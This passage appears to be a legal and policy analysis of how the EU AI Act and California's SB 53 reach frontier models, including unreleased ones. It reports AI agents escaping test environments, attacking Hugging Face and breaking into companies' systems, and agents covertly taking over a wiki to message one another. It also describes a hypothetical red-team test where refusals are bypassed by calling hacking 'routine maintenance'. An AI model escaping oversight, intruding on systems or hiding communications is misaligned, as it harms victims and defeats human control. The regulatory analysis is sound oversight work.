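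The AI Office sends an Article 91 request for the records of the company's adversarial tests. The company replies on time with a report concluding that the model cannot break into a well-defended network. But the company tested only the public version, which refuses most requests for help with hacking. The records do not show what the model could do if a user got around those refusals, so the Office considers them insufficient. The Office could also cite systemic risk as grounds for an evaluation, because the model is above the compute threshold.

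After consulting the Board, the Office asks the company about its safeguards in a structured dialogue. The company mentions that its engineers once tested a version without refusals but kept no transcripts. The Commission then adopts a decision giving the company ten working days to provide access to the model, with and without refusals, through a fast connection to the company's servers. The decision also covers the model's internal reasoning but not its weights, because the testers can work remotely. The company must stop recording the testers' questions but can continue to log who connects.

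The Commission appoints three experts from its standing list. The company objects to one of them and supplies a contract showing she worked for a competitor six months earlier. The Commission replaces her, although it could have decided that the contract did not affect her independence.

Over six weeks, the experts ask the model to carry out 40 simulated attacks on hospital networks. The version without refusals succeeds in 14 of them. The public version refuses at first, but succeeds in 9 of the same 14 once the experts describe the attacks as routine maintenance. The safeguards therefore stop only 5 of the attacks that the model can carry out. The Commission concludes that the model raises a serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk, and that the company's assessment missed it.

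The company could now offer to strengthen the refusals and monitor accounts for signs of hacking, and the Commission could make those promises binding. If the company offered nothing, the Commission could request the same measures under Article 93. It could also open proceedings over the inadequate risk assessment and send preliminary findings. If the hospital attacks were continuing and the documents already pointed to a breach, the Commission could order the company to suspend sales in the Union as an interim measure before the experts finished.

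### Does the AI Office have the staff?

An evaluation like this would take several people months, and the AI Office has few to spare. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July. In a reply to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the Office had more than 140 staff, with more than 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The two figures for the unit may differ because of their dates or because of who was counted as a member.

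Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported 71 people in two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for the risks of the most advanced models. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across both units during 2027, which would bring the total to about 111 if it fills them all and nobody leaves. According to Christoph, the policy organisation Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

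The Office has had difficulty filling senior technical posts before. When it had just over 125 staff, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office had recruited well-qualified researchers but still lacked a head for the safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Outside experts can make up for some of the shortage, but Christoph considers people qualified to evaluate frontier models even scarcer than the Office's own staff. Uuk's proposal to accept recent industry employees until 2028 reflects the same problem.

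The Commission is also constrained by its equipment. In September it said it was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A July action plan on cybersecurity and AI also provides for a dedicated call on EU evaluation capacity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted action plan on cybersecurity and artificial Intelligence*. Until the environments are ready, the Commission will probably have to test most models on their developers' servers, because it would be hard to justify taking a copy of the weights without a safe place to keep it.

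At its present size, the Office could probably manage a few evaluations a year if it chose them carefully and hired outside help. It could not routinely test every new frontier model, especially since the Digital Omnibus has also given it many AI systems to supervise. It will have to rely on what providers tell it about most models.

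## How has the AI Office used its powers since August 2026?

In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office sent information requests to about 30 companies. It then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic further about models that had escaped from tests. By early December 2026 the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company, although Bloomberg reported that it was planning to.

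### Before the powers began

Two cases became public in the weeks just before the Commission gained the power to demand answers or impose fines. In mid-July, an agent running on two OpenAI models left its closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, according to an AFP report carried by Boursorama (2026). At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) attributes those break-ins to a configuration error at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner. Claude had real internet access when it should have been working in a simulation, and it got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

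Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that the companies had informed them of both cases before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express. The officials added that they might need to "follow up more formally". They gave no dates for the briefings, which could have taken place just before the companies published, so their statement is weak evidence that either company reported promptly. It is also unclear whether the briefings were the serious incident reports that Article 55 requires or something less formal.

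### The August requests

Mätzler dates the first letters to 24 August, and Mondaq to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August. Mondaq may have taken its date from Virkkunen's LinkedIn post about the AI Act, which she published on the weekend of 29 August.

The letters covered two subjects: safety and security, and copyright. Accounts differ on how many companies received each.

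| Account | Safety and security | Copyright and training data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borak, 26 August | No figure | No figure | More than 30 companies |
| Boursorama, 1 September | No figure | No figure | More than 30 companies |
| Mondaq | No figure | More than 30 companies | No figure |
| Virkkunen, quoted by TVN24 | About 10 companies | About 20 companies | No figure |

Virkkunen's figures in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* add up to about 30, close to the total the Commission gave the press in August and September. Mondaq has therefore probably applied the overall total to the copyright letters alone. If some companies received both letters, there would be slightly fewer companies than requests.

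The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Virkkunen confirmed to TVN24 that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among them. According to Nemko Digital, the news site Euractiv asked Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, but none had replied when Euractiv published its report.

In the safety letters, the AI Office asked about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. According to Constantin, it asked whether companies run their models in environments that the models cannot break out of. This question about test environments directly concerns what went wrong in July. Nemko Digital reports that the AI Office also asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and how they protect the buildings and equipment that house it.

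The Office asked how companies use outside experts to evaluate their models and what access they give them. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act requires developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, but Article 55 requires adversarial testing without saying that outsiders must do it. The more specific commitment to external evaluation is in the voluntary Code of Practice. A company that has not signed the Code must still answer the Office's questions, but it could dispute that relying on its own testers breaks the law. According to TVN24, the Commission also sent the companies guidance on how an external evaluation should work.

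The monitoring question, as Virkkunen described it in ECO, concerns models already on the market. The company in the running example could answer it fully without mentioning the model it keeps for its own staff. An answer to the question about secure environments is more likely to reveal such a model, since a company may well use the same test environment for all its models.

According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent the copyright letters to companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal dialogues with the Office. It asked them to supply the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. The Office could choose these recipients without inside information because anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, but a missing safety measure is much harder to see from outside.

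The companies had answered the safety letters by early November, about eleven weeks after the first ones went out, and Virkkunen said then that the AI Office was still analysing the replies. The Commission has told AFP that the Act is working because providers have handed over information, but its spokesperson Thomas Regnier declined to give details, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* Without seeing the letters or the replies, outsiders cannot tell whether the Office learned anything the companies had not already published.

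### The German wiki and the Gemini test

While the Office waited for answers, two more cases became public. On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that they wrote roughly 18,000 posts over two months, using the site to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the posts.

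OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report about the wiki, but Regnier would not say when. Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay", and Reuters had found that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company spoke publicly. OpenAI may have met the standard if it told the Commission when its leaders knew, but its position is much weaker if it waited until the researchers had published.

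OpenAI could also argue that no fixed deadline applied. The Code of Practice, which it has signed, allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so the case does not fit easily into either category. Yet a safety regulator would want to hear early about agents that secretly set up a channel for talking to each other. OpenAI said the industry should agree on standards for reporting such events, and it promised a disclosure framework within weeks.

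Google disclosed the second case on 18 September. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that one of Google's Gemini models entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model found information online and guessed login details, apparently treating the companies as part of the exercise. It is unclear whether Google told the Commission before it told the public.

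### The questions about escaped models

OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their incidents. The Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's summary of a 14 October Euronews report.

The date of those requests is uncertain. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the Office had sent the two companies specific questions about the incidents the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, says the Commission contacted the companies about the incidents in October. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), from the German news agency dpa-AFX, supports the earlier date, reporting by 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after several cyberattacks.

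The Office probably asked twice, in October and again on 6 November. KultureGeek also counts two requests to each company. But Commissioner Virkkunen mentioned only the general letters of August and the specific questions of November. If those were the two requests, the October reports could refer to the August letters, which already asked about secure test environments, or to a less formal approach. The November date is more certain than the October one because Virkkunen gave it herself.

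The November questions included how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. KultureGeek adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. It says the replies arrived on 24 November, 18 days after the questions went out, but gives no source for that date.

Two of these questions could affect whether the Commission has a case. Regnier has said the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, so it needs to know whether any victims were in Europe. It also needs to know which models were involved, because OpenAI has said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was an internal research model that it never released. Some members of the European Parliament dispute that the Act covers testing.

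### How the Office finds out what to ask

Asking for the number of incidents is sensible when a regulator does not know what it has missed. If the Office asked only about Hugging Face, a company could answer truthfully and leave out everything else. To answer a question about all incidents, the company has to search its own records. However, it can report only the incidents it has noticed. OpenAI's monitoring did not catch the takeover of the wiki, so an honest answer might have omitted the takeover if the company had given it before the researchers made their discovery.

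This helps explain why the Commission learned of some cases from the press, as Virkkunen said, though she did not name them. The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three break-ins are unlikely to be among them, since officials said in July that the companies had briefed them first. The wiki could plausibly be one, but that depends on the filing date, which Regnier withheld.

Employees may know about an incident before journalists or regulators do. The Commission has launched a whistleblower tool that lets technology workers report illegal conduct confidentially, according to Fortune (2026). A tip could have alerted the AI Office to the wiki during the weeks when OpenAI's leaders knew about it and the public did not. Tips could also help the Office request specific evidence, such as a particular test or internal report.

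The scientific panel also helps the Office decide what to ask. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models that had escaped control. The experts also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors, and whether people can still monitor what advanced models do. Such a meeting can help officials decide which technical records to request, although it is not a qualified alert.

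The EU has also begun to test some models itself, through its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rather than the AI Office. ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026) reports that access to Mythos took months of negotiation because the US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad. An EU official told AFP that the same problem could arise again. The Commission can learn what a model is capable of from ENISA's tests, but not what happened inside a developer's test environment in July.

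### Plans for formal investigations

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or possibly in January. The report relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters said in *Anthropic et OpenAI font l'objet d'enquêtes officielles de l'UE* that it could not immediately verify the report. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies from both companies.

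Press reports have sometimes blurred the difference between a request for information and formal proceedings. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU in October as "investigating" the two companies, which is fair in the everyday sense because officials were trying to find out what had happened. But the Commission can request information without accusing a company of anything. It opens formal proceedings to examine a possible breach, and it establishes an infringement only if it adopts a decision at the end.

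Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, although the Act contains exemptions for research. To prove this, the Commission would need to know what each company had considered before the tests began. Its case would be stronger if OpenAI's staff had never asked what would happen if an agent reached the internet. The escape alone would be weaker evidence of a breach if they had considered that risk and taken reasonable precautions. The replies to the requests are therefore likely to matter more than the published accounts, which the companies wrote after they knew how the tests had ended.

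The Commission also has political and legal reasons to be careful about when it opens formal proceedings. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg noted that formal probes could increase the tension. Once it opens proceedings, the Commission can no longer order urgent interim measures, so officials who expected another escape would have to decide on those measures first.

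## Do the EU powers reach a model that is never released?

The AI Office can probably question the company in the running example about its unreleased model, but the company has good arguments that the Act's full duties do not apply to that model. Legislators wrote the AI Act for products that companies offer on a market, and no article states what happens when a developer keeps a model for itself. Real cases may depend on the answer, since OpenAI has said that a research model it never released was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

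### What the Act covers

Article 2 of the Act (reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*) says that the Act applies to providers that place AI systems on the Union market or put them into service there. For general-purpose models, it mentions only placing on the market.

A company places a model on the EU market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a customer for first use or "for own use in the Union". The words "for own use" fit internal use, but the Act applies them to systems, not to the models inside them. This is the strongest textual argument that the EU powers don't reach unreleased models.

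*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines whether a company could place a model on the market just by using it in its own business. The EU's deforestation regulation supports this reading, because its definition of commercial activity includes use in the trader's own business. Pistillo concedes that the reading would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. This is a serious objection, because legislators would probably not have used both phrases if one covered nearly everything in the other.

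### What the Act excludes

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act systems and models that a company has both developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act does not define scientific research, but recital 25 contrasts it with product-oriented research.

Pistillo distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research by borrowing from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which considers the scale and purpose of the work. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes work such as scaling up production. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to behave deceptively so that they can study deception would count as scientific research, but a model used to find cheaper ways to train the next product would not.

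The comparison is less convincing about scale than about purpose. Pistillo himself points out that the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and still science, and that EU data protection law counts privately funded technological development as scientific research. Even so, the example company would struggle to use this exclusion, because it sells AI models and its staff use the new one for their everyday work.

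Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model or system "prior to" its being placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo argues that this exclusion ends when staff start using a system for real work, because the company has then put it into service. A company could reply that a model it never releases is still in development as long as the company keeps improving it. In a 2024 commentary that Pistillo quotes, Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt called it "difficult to assess" when the Act covers research and testing. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

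Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative test, which a model meets if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The example model used 3,000 times that much compute. But the Article 3(63) definition excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The word "before" is ambiguous for a model that is never released. The company could argue that such a model is always in the period before release, while the Commission could argue that the exception covers only models that will later be released.

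Under Recital 97, quoted by Pistillo, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service it offers to others and the use does not affect people's rights. A model that outsiders depend on therefore does not qualify, even if they never use it directly, and neither does one that the company uses to make decisions about people.

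Recitals explain a law but do not bind anyone by themselves. Pistillo cites rulings in which the EU's Court of Justice used recitals to interpret a rule but refused to let them override one. So a company cannot rely on recital 97 if the articles clearly cover its model, and the Commission cannot use the recital to add internal use to Article 2 if the articles leave it out.

### Internal use that outsiders depend on

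A company that fails one of the conditions in recital 97 loses the exemption, but the Commission still has to show that the company placed the model on the market. The Commission can rely on the same recital for this, because under it a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service.

Pistillo considers this the more persuasive argument for covering internal models. To do useful work, a model needs tools, permissions and an interface, and adding them turns it into a system. When the company lets its staff in the Union use that system, it puts the system into service for its own use. The model inside then counts as placed on the market, even though no customer has seen it.

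Pistillo's conclusion that integration normally brings an internal model within the Act is probably too broad. The exemption for purely internal processes applies "in any case", which suggests that it overrides the rule on integration, but Pistillo quotes the exemption only in a footnote. The rule and the exemption are consistent if integrating a model counts as placing it on the market only when outsiders depend on its internal use or that use affects their rights.

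The Commission's guidelines also support this reading. According to Pistillo, they list a model "used for internal processes" among the examples of placing on the market. Read with recital 97, the example should cover only internal processes that fail the recital's conditions. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer should therefore expect the AI Office to take this position until a court rejects it.

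The Act does not define "essential". On a strict reading, a process is essential only if the company could not provide its product without it. A model that checks every message to a public chatbot for dangerous requests would probably qualify, because the company could not run the chatbot safely without it. A model that writes part of the chatbot's code would not, because engineers could write that code themselves. On a looser reading, a large contribution would be enough, so the coding model might qualify. Training data is harder to classify, because a company may need an internal model to produce the data for its next product but can switch that model off once the product is trained and still serve customers.

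The condition about people's rights does not require a link to a product. A company would probably fail it if it used an unreleased model to reject job applicants or decide which customers' accounts to close. The people affected would presumably have to be in the Union, given the Act's scope.

The example company uses its model for coding and experiments. It sold other models before it had this one, so on the strict reading the new model is not essential to selling them, and nothing suggests that it affects anyone's rights. The exemption probably holds on these facts. After six months of daily use, though, the company may rely on the model more than it realises.

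### Duties that begin with training

The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model". In its view, that lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the first and usually longest stage of training, and ends with the model's retirement. Virkkunen also defended the Act in October by saying that its rules cover the models' lifecycle, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* traces the idea to recitals 114 and 115, which concern risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout a model's life.

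This view makes practical sense because thieves can steal a model's weights before release, and an agent can escape from a test months before release. A provider that waited until release to assess these risks would be too late to prevent either.

Still, the lifecycle determines when duties begin, not which models they cover. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* describes the duties as running from the start of pre-training "once a model qualifies" as a general-purpose model. Pistillo also warns against confusing a provider's duties before releasing a covered model with the question of whether the Act covers internal use. A company that intends to sell a model may have to manage its risks from the first day of training, but it does not follow that a company with no such intention must do the same.

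A company that plans never to release a model may, however, change its mind. The example company has used its model internally for six months, and Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for the same length of time before releasing it. If the company released the model next year, the AI Office could ask how it had managed the risks since training began, including during the months of internal use. A company that had kept no records because it never expected to release the model would struggle to answer. The lifecycle view therefore gives developers a reason to document unreleased models even if the Act does not yet apply to them.

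The guidelines also treat any later development of a large pre-training run by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, never as a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If the example company had made its internal model by further training one of its commercial models, the AI Office could treat both as a single model already on the market, and the company could not avoid the duties by calling the stronger version a research project. A model from a fresh pre-training run has no such link, and we can assume that the example model is one.

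### The duty to notify

Article 52 appears to be the simplest way to reach an unreleased model, because its deadline depends on what the model can do and not on a release date. Under the wording reprinted by the Future of Life Institute, a provider must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition for the systemic-risk class, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it.

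The example model passed the presumptive threshold of 10^25 operations after one thirtieth of its training. If training had lasted 90 days at a steady rate, the model would have crossed the threshold on the third day, and the notice would have been due by the seventeenth day. The company presumably planned the computing in advance, so the notice could have been due earlier. In either case, it would have been due before anyone had used the model for work or decided whether to sell it.

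This early deadline supports the Commission's view that at least some duties apply before release. But Article 52 applies to "general-purpose AI models", so the research exception in Article 3(63) still matters. Recital 97 also says that model providers' duties should apply once the models are placed on the market. The better reading is probably that Article 52 sets the deadline for models that will be placed on the market, without extending the Act to models that never will be.

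The AI Office may still be able to ask about notification. If a company has not notified a model, officials cannot tell whether it has broken the rule or considers itself exempt. They could ask under Article 91 whether the company has trained any other model above 10^25 operations, what it uses the model for and why it has not given notice. The company might object that the Office is using its powers to investigate a model outside the Act. That objection has some force against a demand for every test result, but much less against a few questions about whether an exemption applies. Without such questions, the Office would have to rely on each company's own judgment that it is exempt.

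### Questions through a released model

The AI Office's most promising way to learn about the example model is to ask about the models that the company already sells. It may need information about the unreleased model to check whether the company meets its duties for those models, even if the company has no duties for the unreleased one.

The safety chapter of the Code of Practice shows which questions the Office might ask. Under Measure 7.1, quoted by Pistillo, a signatory's Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including in "the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Measure 7.3 requires a general account of how the company will develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. A signatory that planned to use an unreleased model to improve its commercial one would therefore have to mention this, at least in outline.

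The Code also treats the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. Under Measure 4.2, signatories may proceed with the development, release or use of a model only if they have found its risks acceptable. The Code's glossary defines "use" to include use by the signatory itself. These commitments would apply to internal use of any model the Act covers, but a voluntary code cannot bring other models under the Act.

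How much the AI Office can obtain depends on what the unreleased model does. Suppose the example company uses the model to grade the safety tests of a chatbot it sells in Europe. The Office could reasonably ask how often the grader misses a dangerous answer, since the chatbot's test results are only as reliable as the grader. If the unreleased model merely summarised staff meetings, its test results would have little to do with the chatbot.

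Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider can respond to a market restriction by saying it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggested checking whether companies follow their commitments under the Code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. This could work better when a provider switches models, because a signatory's safety framework covers its general practice. The Office could therefore ask what the company had changed even after it had retired the model involved.

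The Commission can have a right to ask about a model without having a right to test it. Under Article 92, it can require access to the general-purpose model it is evaluating. Officials evaluating the chatbot could demand the grader's error rates and perhaps transcripts of its work. To run their own tests on the grader, they would probably need to show that the Act covers it too.

The company's coding and experiments very likely contribute to at least one of its products. The AI Office could therefore ask what the model does for those products and how the company checks the model's work. If the company had kept the new model completely separate from its commercial ones, the AI Office would learn little this way.

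### A model that leaves its test environment

An unnamed Commission official gave a narrower account of the Act than the lifecycle statements suggest. Punto Informatico quoted the official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act would apply if a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission's spokesperson, Regnier, similarly linked enforcement during testing to an effect on the internal market.

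The official reportedly said that the Act would *become* applicable after the escape, but if the lifecycle view were right for every model, the Act would already apply before it. The two statements would be compatible if the official meant that the Commission would enforce a provider's duties only after something went wrong, even if the provider owed them from the start of training. However, the reported wording is about when the Act applies, not about enforcement priorities.

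The official's account also has no obvious basis in the text of the Act. A company whose model breaks out of a test has not supplied the model to anyone, so it is hard to say that the company has placed it on the market. The Commission could argue that an attack on a stranger's computer is no longer "testing" under Article 2(8). That would remove an exclusion, but the Commission would still need a provision that brings the model within the Act.

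Article 2(1)(c) might help reach an unreleased model, because it covers systems from outside the Union when someone uses their output inside it. Pistillo's example is a foreign developer that runs an internal research system abroad and sends the results to its staff in Europe. A cyberattack fits less well, because the victim does not use the system's output in any ordinary sense. The provision also covers systems rather than models.

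Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models in testing. He described the Act as "product legislation", built around concepts such as placing on the market. Gori noted that under EU product liability law, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He questioned whether that should be enough for an AI developer, or whether regulators should examine what the developer did to prevent the escape. The second approach seems better suited to AI, because a company that didn't want a model to escape may still have done little to prevent it.

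Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, is more confident. He told Soares that the AI Office can obtain access to models, run evaluations and require companies to reduce risks. But when he spoke of restricting or recalling models, he referred to those "placed on the EU market", so even his account does not clearly extend every power to a model that is never released.

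The Commission has treated the Act as covering at least some tests. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The models may already have been on the market or may have reached it later, in which case the lifecycle view would explain the duty to report. The episode is therefore better evidence of the Commission's willingness to act than of its authority over models that are never released.

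On the official's account, the Commission would leave the example model alone because it has not escaped. If a regulator had to wait for an escape, it would learn about the model too late to prevent the first accident.

### The power to prevent a release

The European Commission's power to order interim measures seems to suggest that it has authority before release. In an urgent case, it can prevent a provider from making a model "available on the market", which implies that the model is not yet there. When the enforcement powers began, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) went further and described the Commission as able to evaluate models before release.

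The wording does not settle this question. "Making available" covers each later supply of a model as well as the first, so the Commission could use the power to stop further sales of a model already on the market. The Commission must also first find a likely breach, which means some duty must already apply to the model. CCIA Europe's objection that an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the Act is also relevant here.

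The provision still supports the lifecycle view for a model awaiting release, because it would be strange to let the Commission block a launch if no duty could bind the provider until after the launch. The argument is much weaker for a model that will never be released. An order not to sell the example model would prohibit something the company has no plans to do and leave its engineers free to use the model.

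### Changing one fact at a time

On these facts, the AI Office can probably ask how the example model contributes to the company's products and whether the company has a valid reason for not giving notice of it. It probably cannot demand a full risk assessment or have the model evaluated. Each row of the table changes only one fact.

| Changed fact | Does the Act reach the model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
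| The company sells no AI models in Europe | Probably not | The AI Office has no released model to ask about |
| It made the model by further training one that it sells | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Both versions count as one model, already on the market |
| It plans to release the model in Europe in three months | Yes, on the Commission's reading | Duties cover the whole lifecycle of a model heading for the market |
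| The model checks every message to a chatbot sold in Europe | Probably | The internal use is essential to a service for others |
| The model decides which European job applicants to reject | Probably | The internal use affects people's rights |
| Engineers in a Dublin office use the model to write code | Doubtful | The company has put a system into service in the Union, but its use may still be purely internal |
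| Researchers built the model only to study deception and use it for nothing else | Probably not | The exclusion for scientific research applies |
| An agent running on the model breaks into a French hospital's network | The Commission would probably say yes, but a court might disagree | The attack affects the Union, but the company supplied nothing there |
| Training used 5×10^24 operations | No change | Less computing removes the presumption of systemic risk but does not affect whether the company released the model |

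The AI Office might reach the coding tool used in the Dublin office through its powers over systems, which include inspections and orders to keep records, even if it could not reach the model. The exemption in recital 97 covers the duties for *models*, but the engineers use a *system* that contains one. Article 2 covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the Union, and separately covers anyone in the Union who uses a system for work.

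Pistillo thinks it would be odd for the Act to cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models while leaving out the most capable ones. This would be less odd if the tool containing a powerful model were still covered as a system. But most of the Act's duties on systems depend on what they are used for, and an ordinary coding assistant has few, so the Office might have authority over the tool but very little to check. It would have much more to check if the Dublin office used the same model to screen job applicants, because the Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use.

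The company controls most of the facts in the table, and some are easy to change. It could block access from Dublin in an afternoon, but removing the model from the safety checks on a popular chatbot might take months. The AI Office cannot see these arrangements from outside, but it could ask a provider whether any unreleased model produces training data for its commercial models, tests them or monitors their users, and whether anyone in the Union uses such a model. The company would struggle to argue that those questions are unnecessary, because each concerns a product on the market or the scope of the Act. It could much more easily contest a demand for the unreleased model's weights.

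## What does California learn under SB 53?

SB 53 expressly covers models that a developer uses only internally, so California avoids much of the EU's argument over when a model counts as placed on the market. But the state receives very little detail. A large developer publishes a general account of its safety practices and sends the state confidential summaries and incident reports, but keeps most of the evidence itself.

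The table follows the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which added the Act to the Business and Professions Code, starting at section 22757.10.

| Who can see it | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | A large developer's frontier AI framework, and a transparency report for each frontier model that a developer releases |
| The Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments from internal use, and reports of critical safety incidents |
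| Only the developer | Full risk assessments, test results, and whatever it has redacted from its published documents |

### The published documents

In its frontier AI framework, a large developer must explain how it approaches ten subjects, several of which concern unreleased models. It must describe how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft and tampering. It must also explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

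These describe a method, not results for a particular model. A reader could learn that a company tests its internal models for hacking ability every month, but not whether it has such a model now or how the last test went.

A developer must follow its own framework but can change it. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, the bill sets no standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague, since the state can sue over any specific promise they break.

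The transparency report is due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the supported languages and the intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It can include all this in a system card, the safety document that many developers already publish with a new model.

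Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Suppose a company publishes "the model completed [redacted] of 50 weapons tasks" and explains that the number could help terrorists. It must keep the number, but the Act gives no official a right to see it.

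In a press release, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, contrasted its public disclosures with the EU's system, in which developers disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency. The public learns more under California's law, but the regulator learns less, because the EU AI Office can ask for the evidence behind a safety plan.

### Summaries of risks from internal use

SB 53's most unusual filing requirement is that large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from their internal use of their own frontier models. The company writes the summary, and its own staff will usually have done the assessment too.

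By default, the summaries are due every three months. A developer can choose "another reasonable schedule" by informing the Office in writing, without needing its approval. It could report once a year, or whenever a new model enters internal use. The attorney general could argue in court that a schedule was unreasonable, but the Act does not define "reasonable".

The Act does not prescribe what a summary must contain. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page where developers find the filing portal, repeats the statutory duty without adding a list of contents. A company could therefore probably leave out:

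- the name of the model and the amount of computing used to train it;
- the test scores and the methods behind them;
- how many employees and agents use the model, and for what;
- any disagreement among the staff who assessed it.

A summary must not be materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk, so a company could not report that a model was safe if its own tests had found otherwise. But a few lines saying that the company had assessed the risks of internal coding work and considered them low would probably satisfy the Act, if they were an honest account of the assessment.

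SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. A developer that expected its agents to break into a few small companies and cause modest losses would not have to mention this in a summary.

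It is also unclear whether "internal use" includes testing. The definition of catastrophic risk lists "development, storage, use, or deployment" separately, so a developer could argue that an assessment of risks during testing concerns development, not use. The attorney general could reply that a model working as an agent is in use, whatever the purpose. The distinction matters because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test.

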